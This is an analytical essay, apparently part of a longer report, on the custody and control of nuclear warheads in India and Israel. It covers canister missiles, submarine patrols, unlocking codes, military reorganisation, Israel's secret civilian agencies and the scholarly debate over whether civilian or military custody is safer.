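India stores some of its newer missiles in canisters, sealed tubes that protect the missile from the weather and serve as launchers. Crews can move a canister by road and fire from it quickly. With an older missile, the crew can attach the warhead shortly before launch. A canister is much less useful if the crew has to open it in a crisis to insert a warhead and then reseal it, so it makes most sense to fit the warhead before the canister is sealed.

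India's World recounts Narang's 2018 argument that India's arsenal was already changing. DRDO had advertised the Agni-V, a long-range missile, as ready to launch "from anywhere at anytime", and its video of a January 2015 test showed the launch tube's seal intact until the missile left the tube. Narang concluded that the old picture of an arsenal kept in separate parts "may no longer be accurate".

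A test launch from a sealed canister is good evidence of what the missile can do, but weaker evidence of how India stores it. Test missiles carry no nuclear warheads, so an unbroken seal in a test is not evidence of where India keeps the real ones. India could keep unarmed missiles in its canisters in peacetime and fit the warheads at a depot when a crisis began. It would lose some of the speed that canisters allow, but it has accepted delays before.

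When the Federation of American Scientists announced the 2024 edition of the Bulletin's notebook on India, it drew attention to warheads and canister missiles. Kristensen and Korda went further in 2026, writing that canisters and submarine patrols suggest India "could be shifting" towards keeping some warheads mated in peacetime. But they have been more cautious about canisters than about submarines when counting deployed warheads, and have not counted any on Indian land-based missiles.

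Sealing warheads inside even a few missiles would greatly change civilian custody. A military unit holds a sealed missile, so BARC's scientists can't reach the core without the unit's cooperation. They could still inspect and refurbish the warhead at intervals, but the military would have custody of it between visits. The risk from accidents would also change. When India mistakenly fired a conventional BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan in 2022, there was no reason to suspect that it carried a nuclear core. If India kept nuclear missiles ready to fire, that would no longer be certain in a similar accident.

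### Submarines and their warheads

India has three nuclear-powered submarines that can fire ballistic missiles, and expects a fourth.

| Submarine | Status | Missile tubes |
|---|---|---|
| INS Arihant | In service | 4 |
| INS Arighaat | In service | 4 |
| INS Aridhaman | In service, reportedly since April 2026 | 8 |
| INS Arisudan | Expected in 2027 | 8 |

The government has not officially announced that Aridhaman is in service. According to the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026), Indian media confirmed its commissioning on 3 April through sources in the defence establishment. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, posted a line in Hindi that day celebrating the submarine's power. Submarines spend much of their time under repair or travelling to and from patrol areas, but a navy with three can in principle keep one on patrol at all times.

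In a May 2026 essay summarised in India's World, the political scientist Kunal Singh argues that patrols without warheads would waste much of the money India has spent on three submarines. Loading the warheads in a crisis would be difficult, and could alarm an enemy or tempt it to strike while the submarines were still in harbour.

India could still have run patrols with unarmed missiles for a time, wasteful as that would be, because they give crews most of the practice they need. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced Arihant's first deterrence patrol in November 2018, he did not disclose what it had carried. A former admiral later told The Wire that it had nuclear-tipped missiles in its tubes, but The Wire did not name him, so readers can't judge whether he was in a position to know.

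SIPRI has counted 12 Indian warheads as deployed rather than stored, the first time it has done so for India. Kristensen and Korda think these warheads may now go to sea. They also wrote that China and India may have begun occasionally keeping warheads on high operational alert.

The number 12 probably comes from the submarine's capacity, not from any sighting of warheads. Arihant has four tubes that can each hold three K-15 missiles. The estimate is a reasonable inference from the purpose of a patrol, what the submarine can carry and what India has announced, but the same evidence would also fit a submarine carrying dummy missiles.

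India's defence ministry has neither confirmed nor denied the estimate, and according to India's World it did not respond when SIPRI published. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air power think tank, argued that journalists covering the story had confused high alert with the normal operation of strategic submarines. The distinction is fair, because a submarine can carry complete weapons without being ready to fire them within minutes, especially if the crew has to wait for a code.

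An adviser at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division took the opposite view, writing that the yearbook vindicated what he had been documenting for years, StratNews Global reported. Both reactions are predictable, since Pakistan gains an argument for its own submarine weapons if India has dropped its restraint, and Indian analysts have reason to play down the change.

The missiles limit what India gains from such patrols. The K-15 has a range of only about 700 kilometres, enough to threaten parts of Pakistan but not China's main cities. The newer K-4 can fly about 3,500 kilometres. Arighaat has fired it twice, most recently in December 2025, but Kristensen and Korda think it needs more tests. Even with the K-4, a submarine would have to patrol the northern Bay of Bengal, roughly 3,200 kilometres from Beijing, to have the city in range. India is therefore unlikely to depend on its submarines against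 China yet, and it could keep armed patrols rare without losing much.

### Who has the weapons on board

If a submarine sails with complete weapons, its crew has physical custody of them. India has not disclosed who is formally responsible for them on patrol. The armed forces' doctrine assigns control of all the warheads to the Strategic Forces Command, which would make that command responsible. In theory the government could send a BARC official to sea as the legal custodian, but civilian custody would then be mainly a formality, because the official would live among the crew, depend on them and be unable to take the cores anywhere.

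Civilians can keep authority over the use of nuclear weapons after giving up custody of them. Under the 2003 statement, only the Political Council can authorise nuclear use, even when the weapons are loaded on a submarine. Civilians can enforce that authority on land by refusing to hand over a core, but at sea they have to rely on the crew's obedience or on a lock that the crew can't open.

Codes can do two different jobs, which public discussion often confuses. An authentication code lets officers check that an order came from someone entitled to give it, by comparing the code in the message with one in their safe. This keeps the crew from acting on an impostor's order, but it doesn't physically stop them from firing without any order. A permissive action link does, as long as the crew doesn't have its code.

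To keep control through such a lock, the Political Council would keep the code off the submarine, and headquarters would transmit it with the order to fire. Very-low-frequency radio can reach a submerged submarine, and although it carries little information, it could carry a short code.

| Arrangement | Who has the weapon | What prevents a launch without an order |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in separate stores | BARC, DRDO and the armed forces, one part each | Nobody has a complete weapon |
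| Complete weapon, with the unlocking code held ashore by civilians | The crew | The crew can't arm the warhead |
| Complete weapon, with the unlocking code on board or no lock at all | The crew | Discipline, and rules that require several people to act together |

Holding the code only in New Delhi brings back the always/never problem, because an attack on the capital could leave the submarine's crew unable to use its weapons. India built its submarines to retaliate after that kind of attack. The government could give copies of the code to ministers elsewhere, which would preserve civilian control as long as one of them survived and could reach a transmitter. It could also give copies to senior officers, or put the code in a safe on board that opens only under certain conditions.

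The alternate chains of command that ministers approved in 2003 may determine who gets these copies, but the government has never published them or disclosed whether Indian warheads have permissive action links. The authorisation codes that The African describes could unlock the warheads or only verify messages. If they unlock the warheads and civilians hold them, India could deploy a dozen warheads at sea and keep most of the control that separate storage gave it. If they only verify messages, the crew of an armed submarine already has more independent power over nuclear weapons than any Indian general on land has had.

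Evidence on this point would do more to settle the argument than a better count of warheads. It could be testimony from a former submarine captain or national security adviser that the crew could not arm the missiles alone, or a description of the lock from DRDO. Britain has publicly acknowledged that its submarines have no such locks, so a government can discuss whether it uses them without giving away a code.

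The estimates for 2026 put at most about 6 per cent of India's warheads in military custody at sea. This fits the threat explanation. BARC and DRDO still make the warheads and reportedly store most of their parts. But India expects eventually to operate six to eight missile submarines, with the later ones larger. If it keeps one or two of them armed and on patrol at all times, civilian custody will cover a shrinking share of the weapons that India could use soonest in retaliation.

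### The Strategic Forces Command and the theatre commands

India is also planning the biggest reorganisation of its armed forces in decades, and it has not made public where the nuclear command will fit. The army, navy and air force now run 17 single-service regional commands. The government wants to merge these into three theatre commands, each with one officer directing all the soldiers, ships and aircraft in its area. Business Standard's *Where's the theatre-command plan headed?* (2026) lists a western theatre facing Pakistan, a northern one facing China and a maritime one for both coasts. It reports that four-star officers from the air force, army and navy, respectively, would probably lead them.

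The three service chiefs would then recruit, train and equip the forces but no longer run operations. The Chief of Defence Staff, India's top military post since 2019, and a vice-chief with operational authority would rank above the theatre commanders. The Strategic Forces Command already draws on all three services, so the merger does not require the government to abolish it, but it would operate alongside new commands and under new superiors.

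The theatre commands plan advanced slowly in 2026. Military leaders had sent three proposals to the defence minister by early May, according to Rediff's *Theatre Commands Plan Gains Momentum* (2026). In late October the defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, was still waiting for approval from the Cabinet Committee on Security, which makes the final decision, Rediff's *Theatre Commands* (2026) reported. On 16 November the Chief of Defence Staff, General N. S. Raja Subramani, told a security summit that the theatre commands were an operational imperative, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Theatre Commands an Operational Imperative* (2026). He expected India to be well on its way to creating them before the next summit, according to Webindia123's *Theatre Commands are operational imperative, not administrative requirement* (2026).

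In April, The Week's *Who will control India's nuclear weapons after military theaterisation?* found no clear decision on the Strategic Forces Command and discussed two ways of upgrading it. The government could make it a theatre command, equal in rank to the other three, or give it the standing of a separate service, as China did with its rocket force in the reforms that began in 2015. The government could also leave it roughly where it is, directly under India's Nuclear Command Authority.

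The nuclear commander's rank could affect who prevails in a crisis. He now ranks with the vice-chiefs of the three services, below a four-star officer, and each theatre commander would outrank him. Many of India's fighter aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. In a war with Pakistan, the western theatre commander would want them for conventional raids, while the nuclear commander might want to hold some back. If both answered to the same vice-chief, a military officer would settle the dispute. If the nuclear commander kept his separate line to the Political Council, ministers could settle it, though perhaps more slowly.

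The submarines pose a similar problem. The maritime commander would need to know roughly where they were, to keep other Indian vessels from hunting them by mistake. But if he also commanded them, one officer would control both the conventional war at sea and the submarines' nuclear weapons. A separate nuclear command keeps those decisions apart and gives a prime minister one officer to question about every nuclear force.

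None of these options requires BARC or DRDO to give up anything, because they concern the command of forces and not the storage of cores. The Week nevertheless treats the handling, storage and upkeep of the weapons as matters the reorganisation must settle. A larger nuclear command, with a four-star general and its own engineers and guards, could argue more strongly for storing complete warheads itself. Ministers could refuse, or they could agree in private, because the Cabinet Committee on Security made the 2003 arrangements and can change them without a vote in parliament.

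## Israel: civilian custody under official secrecy

Israel has never published a law, order or press statement about who holds its nuclear weapons. The historian Avner Cohen has concluded that civilians under the prime minister, rather than the military, have held them since Israel improvised its first devices in 1967. By his account, Israel went years without settling whether the custodians should obey the prime minister or the defence minister if the two disagreed.

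### What the evidence can support

Nearly everything public about Israeli custody comes from Cohen's interviews with retired officials and the papers he has collected. The most important documents are still secret, including the 1952 order that created the Israel Atomic Energy Commission and the 1966 papers that founded the weapons agency. Cohen therefore can't compare what people told him with the rules they worked under. In *Israel*, Cohen (2008) calls his core facts tentative, partial and sometimes speculative.

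A retired colonel can credibly recall in an interview that a plan existed and which generals saw it. He is a less reliable source on whether those generals had the authority to approve it, because that may depend on a document he never read. Many questions about custody depend on such documents.

Cohen cites only "personal knowledge" for the abolition of the weapons agency and for parts of his account of how Israel first deployed its weapons. He may well be right, since his informants included people who had run the programme, but readers cannot check these claims because he cites no interview they could consult.

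Israel's military censor requires the press to attribute any mention of the country's nuclear weapons to foreign sources. Cohen often uses such attributions in *Governance and Political Control in the Israeli Nuclear System*, an article for an Israeli army journal. They may be there to satisfy the censor rather than to express doubt, so they are a poor guide to how sure he is. He has also taken sides, going to court in 2016 to demand a law on the atomic energy commission.

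### Why the army stayed outside

Israel's nuclear work began in the army. In the summer of 1948 the army's science corps formed a unit under Major Israel Dostrovsky, a chemist, to survey the Negev desert, where it found only small amounts of uranium. Many field commanders thought the corps had contributed little to the war of 1948–49. When the chief of staff, Yigael Yadin, shrank the army after the war, the corps' research centres moved to the defence ministry and became civilian. The army thus gave up the forerunner of the nuclear programme when little was at stake.

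The prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, created the Israel Atomic Energy Commission in June 1952. He appointed his scientific adviser, Ernst David Bergmann, as chair and kept the commission's existence secret for two years. The commission had no reactor until Shimon Peres, the defence ministry's director-general, persuaded France to help build one near Dimona.

Ben-Gurion did not ask the army for its opinion of Dimona. He told the chief of staff, Moshe Dayan, as a trusted individual and not as the army's representative, and a few other sympathetic officers also knew. According to Cohen, this was because Ben-Gurion expected some senior officers to oppose the project on strategic grounds and to see it as a competitor for their budget. Ben-Gurion and Peres therefore paid for much of it with private donations from abroad. Peres later wrote that they had raised more than $40 million, about half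 the cost of the reactor.

Cohen concludes that civilian control suited everyone. The generals doubted the project's value and had little wish to run it, so nobody had to keep them away by force. The scientists did not want to report to the army. Fear of a coup plays no part in this explanation.

Israel's nuclear program was under civilian control, but the atomic energy commission did not control it. Peres chose an army engineer, Colonel Manes Pratt, to build Dimona, and Pratt left the army to do it. In February 1958 the commission's other members reportedly resigned together, complaining that they had not met since 1956. Bergmann stayed on as chairman and was the only remaining member.

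Ben-Gurion did not let other political leaders debate the purpose of the project until the summer of 1962, when he called a small private conference. Peres and Dayan argued that Israel could not keep up with the Arab states in a conventional arms race and should base its defence on nuclear deterrence. Yigal Allon and Israel Galili, leaders of a smaller party in his coalition, replied that Israel's enemies would then get nuclear weapons too, and that a small country would be the most vulnerable. Ben-Gurion compromised. He let work on Dimona continue and approved a missile project with a French company, but he refused to give the nuclear project more money, and he authorised another armoured brigade.

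According to Cohen, this conference was the origin of the principle that the bomb is an insurance policy under the prime minister and not another weapon in the army's custody. That judgement relies on hindsight, since the participants seem to have argued about the army's doctrine and budget, not about who would guard a bomb that did not yet exist. The decision still affected custody, because an army that plans only for conventional war does not train people to look after warheads or build places to store them.

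### The Minhal and its two superiors

By the mid-1960s two organisations were doing most of the work on Israel's nuclear weapons. Dimona produced the plutonium, while Rafael, the defence ministry's weapons developer, designed the explosive device. Only Peres had coordinated them, and he left the ministry in 1965. Levi Eshkol, who had succeeded Ben-Gurion as prime minister and defence minister, decided to put the two under one management.

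In the spring of 1966 Eshkol announced that he was reviving the atomic energy commission, with himself as chairman and Dostrovsky as director-general. Dostrovsky would also head a new secret agency, the Minhal Mada'i ("scientific administration"), which took over Dimona and the relevant parts of Rafael. Cohen writes that the Minhal, not the army, was presumed to be the sole custodian of whatever the project produced.

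The Minhal belonged to the defence ministry, which provided its money, security and supplies, but the prime minister had the final say on nuclear policy. Eshkol's deputy at the ministry, Zvi Dinstein, supervised Dostrovsky from day to day. This arrangement caused no trouble as long as Eshkol was both prime minister and defence minister.

As early as 1954, Moshe Sharett, who was prime minister but not defence minister, asked Ben-Gurion which of the two offices had authority over the atomic energy commission. Ben-Gurion replied that when he founded it, he had not asked himself whether he was acting as prime minister or as defence minister.

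### The devices of 1967

In May 1967 Israel was preparing for war with Egypt. Munya Mardor, the head of Rafael, wrote in his diary on 28 May that he had watched teams assemble a weapon system of "enormous, perhaps fateful, value". He published the entry in 1981 without explaining what the system was. Cohen, citing an unnamed Israeli source, reports that the teams had improvised two, or possibly three, nuclear devices.

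Colonel Yitzhak Ya'akov, the army's senior officer for weapons development, saw one of the devices and drew up a plan to explode it over an empty part of the eastern Sinai desert. He called the plan Shimshon, Hebrew for Samson. Israeli strategists then believed that a country that had never admitted having the bomb would have to demonstrate one before it could use another.

Ya'akov divided the operation between civilians and soldiers. One helicopter would carry the device and the Minhal's staff, and a second would carry commandos, signallers, medics and Ya'akov himself. Dostrovsky would be in overall charge and take orders from the prime minister, while Ya'akov would command the soldiers and take orders from the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin. On landing, the team would set up communications with the prime minister and Rabin.

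This arrangement gave each side a veto, because the soldiers needed the Minhal's staff to prepare the device and the civilians needed the army to reach the site. But Ya'akov told Cohen in 1999 that there were no standing procedures and no well-defined lines of command. The people in the desert would have had no rule for whose order to obey if Eshkol had ordered the explosion and Rabin had told his men to wait.

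Ya'akov recalled that Rabin had approved the plan, but he did not know whether Rabin had the authority to do so. He also vaguely remembered a low-level misunderstanding over custody. Cohen got the impression that the army never had custody of the devices. This impression relies on Ya'akov's incomplete memory 32 years after the event, but the seating plan supports it, since the device was to travel with the civilians.

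Ya'akov's team was ready on 5 June, the first day of the war, but Israel won within a week and never needed the plan. Cohen doubts that the country's leaders seriously considered using it. Ya'akov sometimes described it as a real plan and sometimes as an amateurish improvisation.

Three days before the war, Eshkol had to give up the defence ministry to Dayan. Within hours Dayan removed Dinstein and gave his powers over the Minhal to his own aide, the former chief of staff Tzvi Zur. The Minhal kept custody of the devices, but Eshkol no longer had his own man supervising it. He lost much of his influence over the agency just as Israel had its first devices to guard.

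Yadin and Galili quickly drafted a short paper to limit the damage. It barred the defence minister from ordering the use of unconventional weapons without the prime minister's approval. It also listed the officials whom the prime minister could summon directly for information, with the defence minister's knowledge. The paper did not cover Zur's daily supervision of the Minhal, the power that had just changed hands.

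In his later article, Cohen argues that Eshkol never made a considered decision to assemble the devices. The professionals thought that a prime minister should have that option in an emergency, and once begun, their work continued without such a decision. Cohen thinks that during 1968 Eshkol, by then in poor health, realised that the defence ministry was creating a permanent nuclear capability without his explicit approval. There is little evidence of what Eshkol thought, but if Cohen is right, civilian custody did not even ensure that the elected leader decided whether Israel became a nuclear power.

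### What "introducing" nuclear weapons meant

Golda Meir became prime minister after Eshkol died in February 1969, and Dayan stayed on as defence minister. Early in her term they replaced the emergency paper of 1967 with a longer one, which insiders called the "Constitution". It set out which decisions the defence minister could take alone and which needed the prime minister or a wider group of ministers. Meir and Dayan exchanged signed letters to confirm it. As far as Cohen knows, the document also required both of them to agree before anyone activated a nuclear weapon, but the text is still secret.

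Israel had promised for years not to be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968 an American defence official, Paul Warnke, asked Rabin, by then ambassador in Washington, what "introduce" meant. Rabin answered that Israel would be keeping its promise as long as it did not test a weapon or announce that it had one. Warnke thought that a country with all the parts of a weapon had a weapon, whether or not it had put them together.

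The disagreement lost most of its importance on 26 September 1969, when Meir met President Richard Nixon alone at the White House. Neither side appears to have signed anything. Their understanding left Israel free to decide what the promise required.

Meir and Dayan gave this task to a committee under Zur. It decided that Israel should keep its weapons unassembled, a stricter rule than the one Rabin had described. The cores would stay with the Minhal, whose employees alone would guard and service them, while the armed forces kept the aircraft and missiles. Cohen bases this on personal knowledge and on testimony that Zur gave to the Rabin Center, an Israeli archive. Dostrovsky, the head of the Minhal, sat on the committee and so helped write the rule that gave his agency custody.

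Over the next few years, the Minhal set up its own store, the air force adapted a few French Mirage jets to carry the weapons, and work continued on a missile base. A joint unit of the Minhal and the army linked the store to the forces that would deliver the weapons. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that at one stage nobody could arm a weapon without the approval of the prime minister, the defence minister and the chief of staff. This would have given the army a veto over weapons it did not hold, but no other source has confirmed his account.

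### Dayan's proposal in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By the next afternoon Dayan had visited both fronts and feared for the country's survival. According to minutes the Israel State Archive released in 2010, he told Meir and her colleagues that Israel would have to abandon its forward positions, even if some of the men there had to surrender. The minutes stop at 4.20 p.m., when the chief of staff and most of the aides left the room.

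*Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Cohen, 2013) describes what happened next, based on the testimony of Arnan Azaryahu, who advised Galili, one of the ministers present. Dayan asked Meir to let Shalheveth Freier, Dostrovsky's successor at the Minhal, begin preparing a nuclear demonstration. Dayan argued that starting early would save about half a day if Israel later needed one. Galili and Allon objected, Meir refused, and Freier never gave the briefing he had come to give.

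Because the weapons were stored in parts, Dayan had to start with a request that other ministers could hear and reject. If complete bombs had been waiting on aircraft, preparing early would not have saved half a day, and he would have had less reason to ask. Civilian custody was supposed to restrain the armed forces, but here the risk of moving too fast came from civilians. Dayan was a civilian minister, although a former general, and the serving chief of staff had already left the room.

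This story warrants caution. Azaryahu was 91 when Cohen recorded him in 2008, and he could not name the day of the meeting, which Cohen worked out himself. He wrongly remembered the chief of staff being present from the start, and he included a discussion from another meeting. Cohen calls him an eyewitness, but only Meir and her senior ministers seem to have stayed for this part, and Galili spoke to Azaryahu as it broke up, so at least some of the account is probably second-hand. Cohen believes that people tend to remember the core of a dramatic event even when they get the surrounding details wrong, which is plausible for an event this unusual.

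The rival story is weaker. *Time* magazine reported in 1976 that Meir had ordered the assembly of 13 bombs. Hersh later added that Israel used a nuclear alert to blackmail the United States into sending arms. Both Freier and Yuval Ne'eman, a physicist who handled sensitive communications with Washington for Dayan during the war, publicly rejected Hersh's version. They had an obvious interest in denying it, but Hersh relied on an unnamed official, and the released minutes of the meeting he described contain nothing about nuclear weapons. The minutes are weak evidence against him, however, because Israeli ministers avoided the subject while anyone was taking notes.

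Cohen thinks that Dayan and Zur may have ordered preliminary steps earlier on the day of Meir's refusal, possibly with her knowledge, though he has no firm proof. He mentions evidence that nuclear components were moved to air bases. A 2013 study he co-wrote for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, also found that Israel probably took some early precautions, but that it did not intend them as a signal to anyone.

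Cohen has interpreted these events in two ways. In the later article he cites the meeting as proof that any change in the weapons' status needed the prime minister's approval and that Dayan accepted this. In the 2019 paper he considers it unclear whether Freier took his instructions from Meir's office or from Dayan's. The first interpretation fits what Dayan did in the meeting, but the second fits the whole day better. Before asking permission for a large step, Dayan may already have taken a smaller one that he thought was within his powers. The "Constitution" might show whether he was right.

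Even if Dayan did act alone, he apparently did so through Zur and the Minhal. Civilian custody would then have kept the army out of the decision, as designed, but would not have guaranteed that the prime minister made it.

### The two-minister rule and the end of the Minhal

The army gained a larger role after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraqi missiles hit Israel. The defence minister, Moshe Arens, thought the civilian custodians and the armed forces had become too rigidly separated. He decided to create a Directorate for Special Means ("special means" was a euphemism for nuclear weapons). Arens later recalled that the new chief of staff, Ehud Barak, wanted the directorate inside the army under his own command and threatened to resign if he did not get it. Arens refused, and they compromised on a joint office of the ministry and the army. This is the clearest known case of an Israeli general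 trying to bring part of the nuclear organisation under military control.

The government later abolished the Minhal in a reform that took effect around 2011. In 2019 Cohen wrote that the atomic energy commission was now the only body overseeing nuclear affairs. But in the later article he says the Minhal's powers went partly to the commission and partly to the special means directorate, which answers to both the defence minister and the chief of staff. He does not specify which powers went to each. The official notice of the reform has disappeared from the commission's website, so Cohen had to quote it from Wikipedia.

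| Body | Period | Answers to | Role, as Cohen reconstructs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Since 1952 | Prime minister | Public face of the programme, and its main managing agency since about 2011 |
| Minhal | 1966 to about 2011 | Prime minister on policy, defence ministry from day to day | Ran the weapons project and stored, serviced and assembled the weapons |
| Directorate for Special Means | Since 1991 | Defence minister and chief of staff | Joint office of the ministry and the army for nuclear matters |
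| Armed forces | Throughout | Defence minister | Operate the aircraft, missiles and submarines |

If the commission took over the stores, civilians still have custody and only the agency's name has changed. If the directorate took over some of them, it is less clear that custody is still fully civilian, because retired generals have led the directorate, with a serving officer as deputy. The usual description of Israel's custody as civilian is therefore well supported for the 1970s, but applying it today assumes that custody has remained civilian.

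The best recent evidence about authority comes from Barak, who later served as both prime minister and defence minister. In March 2019 he told a *Haaretz* podcast that no single person could take a significant decision on Israel's "strategic" systems. He said two people had to agree, usually the prime minister and the defence minister. If one politician held both posts, another minister had to serve as the second person.

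Barak gave examples. After Yitzhak Rabin's assassination in November 1995, Peres took over both of Rabin's posts. The next day, Peres and the attorney general looked for a minister who understood the strategic systems, and they chose Barak. When Barak later held both posts, he appointed David Levy. Barak's testimony is more convincing than a general assurance would be because he describes particular events in which he took part.

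Barak, however, cited the rule to criticise a political opponent over a scandal: Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, had agreed to Germany's sale of submarines to Egypt without his defence minister's knowledge. A prime minister could apparently ignore the rule on a submarine sale. It may be harder to ignore when launching a weapon, if two people have to supply codes. Cohen reports a belief that Israel fitted its warheads with permissive action links in the 1980s and 1990s, but it is not known who has the codes.

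How well the rule works also depends on who the second person is. A prime minister who holds both posts picks that person, who may then find it hard to refuse the prime minister. Still, the rule is stricter than the American one, under which the president alone can order a nuclear launch.

### Secrecy and accountability

Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in December 1960 that Israel was building a research reactor for peaceful purposes. Earlier that year, American diplomats in an Israeli helicopter had noticed a construction site in the Negev, according to *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent. No Israeli government has since made a public factual statement about Dimona, according to Cohen's chapter on Israel in *Governing the Bomb*.

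Secrecy kept almost everyone out of the project, including generals. Around 1962 Ben-Gurion let seven senior members of the Knesset approve the project's budget, but they could not take notes at their briefings. Cohen thinks Ben-Gurion wanted to meet a legal requirement while keeping the project secret. Peres later admitted that the early project had broken the normal rules and perhaps the law.

Oversight has grown since then. A Knesset subcommittee whose name is secret apparently deals with nuclear matters, and a former chairman of its parent committee has said it receives regular briefings. The State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, has had wide powers since 1988 and put permanent staff at Dimona in the 1990s. The nuclear agency also has panels of former scientists, officers and economists to review its work.

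Senior officials of the atomic energy commission cite this as evidence that opacity is compatible with auditing and the rule of law. An auditor with the right clearances can indeed find waste or a broken rule without publishing anything. Cohen replies that outsiders cannot judge how well the auditors do this. The Comptroller keeps every nuclear report secret and withholds some even from the Knesset, which has few staff and no independent experts to test what the government tells it. In 2004 a panel led by a former minister found that supervision of the defence establishment as a whole was "partial, flawed and arbitrary".

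Defenders of opacity also argue on strategic grounds that it lets Israel deter its enemies without openly threatening them, avoids a dispute with Washington and puts less pressure on its neighbours to build their own bombs. Cohen accepts much of this argument. He also reports that the Israeli public overwhelmingly supports the policy, and he finds it paradoxical that citizens have democratically given up their right to know.

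That support deserves some weight, but less than it would if Israelis had heard the arguments. The censor bans the words "nuclear weapons" in reports about Israel and substitutes phrases such as "nuclear option". Few people can form a view on who should guard the warheads, or whether two ministers are enough, when newspapers can't state as a fact that the warheads exist. Support for the secrecy therefore doesn't show that Israelis approve of the custody arrangements.

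In 2016 Cohen and other citizens asked the High Court of Justice to require a law on the atomic energy commission, which had operated for more than sixty years under government decisions alone. The government replied that the court could not order anyone to legislate and that the cabinet may act wherever no law exists. It added that the commission's secret rules were adequate and that a public law might damage the policy of opacity.

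The judges rejected the government's request to dismiss the case without a hearing. They heard it on 7 September 2017, partly behind closed doors with only the state's representatives present, and ruled against the petitioners twelve days later. Justice Esther Hayut wrote that whether a law was needed was an important question that the legislature should consider seriously, but that it gave the court no grounds to intervene.

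The government's fear that legislation would undermine opacity seems exaggerated. A law could name the officials who appoint the commission's director and audit its work without mentioning weapons. But a law that named the custodian of the warheads would acknowledge that they exist. Pakistan, where the army holds the weapons, has a public statute on its nuclear command, while Israel, where civilians are thought to hold them, does not.

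### Submarines and the fighting with Iran

Israel's navy has German-built submarines that outside experts think can fire nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Israel decided to buy the first three after the 1991 Gulf War, partly because foreign intelligence services had failed to discover how far Iraq's nuclear programme had gone. Planners thought they needed at least three to keep one at sea at all times. The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) puts the fleet at six.

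In 2019 Cohen did not know whether these submarines carry nuclear weapons, or whether sailors or civilians would look after them. In the later article he finds it reasonable to assume that Israel still separates civilian and military responsibilities in principle. He offers no new evidence for this, and a separation in principle would not show who can reach the warheads during a patrol.

Israel has more ways to preserve civilian custody than India does. Its submarines also do conventional work, so they can go on useful patrols without nuclear weapons and load them only in a crisis. *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reports that American experts think the submarines' unusually wide tubes may be for a cruise missile called the Popeye Turbo. Such a missile can be stored in the torpedo room, where a civilian technician might be able to work on it. In principle,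 Israel could send cores to sea separately from their missiles, in the care of the agency's own staff. It is not known whether it has ever done so.

Keeping the warheads ashore would weaken the reason for having submarines, because a boat that has to return to port for its warheads is no use if an attack has destroyed the port. Sending technicians to sea with the warheads would avoid that problem, but they would depend on the crew just as an Indian official on a submarine would. Their custody would therefore be a weak check on the crew unless the weapons also needed a code held ashore.

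The fighting with Iran has made the safety of the stores on land more urgent. A picture in The National's report of November 2026 shows a kindergarten in the town of Dimona damaged by an Iranian missile strike. Israel has not disclosed where it keeps its cores. If many of them are near Dimona, more accurate missiles could threaten them and the people who assemble the weapons, which would strengthen the case for dispersing warheads to military bases or to sea.

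Outside researchers can use satellite images to detect construction, but not to determine whether the guards at a storage site work for the atomic energy commission or the army. In November 2026, American experts reported a new round building at Dimona, about as wide as the reactor. They think the reactor is nearing the end of its life.

Political change in the United States could affect custody more directly. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* reports growing pressure in Washington to end Israel's nuclear ambiguity. Israel began keeping its weapons unassembled to honor a promise to the Americans. If it openly declared its arsenal, that promise would no longer be a reason to keep the cores apart, and the armed forces could ask for complete weapons on military grounds alone.

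## Whether civilian or military custody has been safer

Scholars disagree about whether soldiers look after nuclear weapons less safely than civilians do. If they do, handing complete weapons to the armed forces, as Israel might one day do, would be riskier. Pakistan, India and Israel have between them had a nuclear smuggling network, a large leak of secrets, an accidental missile launch into a neighbouring country and several attacks on military bases. Weak outside supervision explains more of this record than whether custody was civilian or military, but the record is short and much of it is secret.

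### The argument about officers

In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2001) argues that officers are more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war, an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. He says officers tend to think war is inevitable, so they would rather fight it early. They are trained to defeat the enemy, and they leave the political aftermath to others. They also like to attack, because the attacker can follow its own plan while the other side has to improvise.

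Much of Sagan's evidence is American. In a later chapter, *More Will Be Worse*, he quotes an August 1953 memorandum in which General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, urged the Joint Chiefs to prepare for a possible general war before the Soviet Union had enough bombs to destroy the United States. President Eisenhower rejected such ideas, asking a group of officers in June 1954, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" But Eisenhower was a retired general, so a person's office may matter more than military training.

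Sagan also expects accidents in any kind of organisation. A nuclear command has so many interacting parts that nobody can foresee every way it might fail, and each extra alarm or backup adds to the complexity. The short distance between India and Pakistan makes it harder to stop one mistake from causing another. Organisations also tend to change their habits only after something has gone wrong. Sagan recommends very small arsenals, with weapon parts kept in separate places and civilian organisations in control of the warheads, which is close to what India reportedly has.

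Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that soldiers may be more cautious than civilians. He wrote that generals dislike fighting even conventional wars under unfamiliar conditions, and that nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like or what would happen after the first city was hit. He accepted that one might prefer civilian control but did not think it was necessary to prevent nuclear war. He also expected any new nuclear state to take good care of its weapons, because it would want to avoid retaliation for an accident.

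The two disagree less than it seems. Sagan concedes that officers may be no keener than civilians on military intervention in general. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, President Truman's senior military and civilian advisers both recommended against using the atomic bomb there. Sagan's claim is about the years when a rival is getting its first nuclear weapons, and for those years the American record supports him. However, Twining and his colleagues were giving advice, which generals can do without custody of the weapons. Their views would make military custody dangerous only if officers could act on them without permission.

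A third view is that any custodian becomes dangerous if nobody outside the organisation can inspect it and force it to change. Sagan's own evidence supports this. In 2001 he found no independent body in Pakistan that could check either the military planners or the scientists. India had a nuclear regulator, but its chairman lost his post after identifying safety problems at power reactors. The director of BARC, which reportedly keeps India's cores, appointed the safety board that was supposed to monitor the centre.

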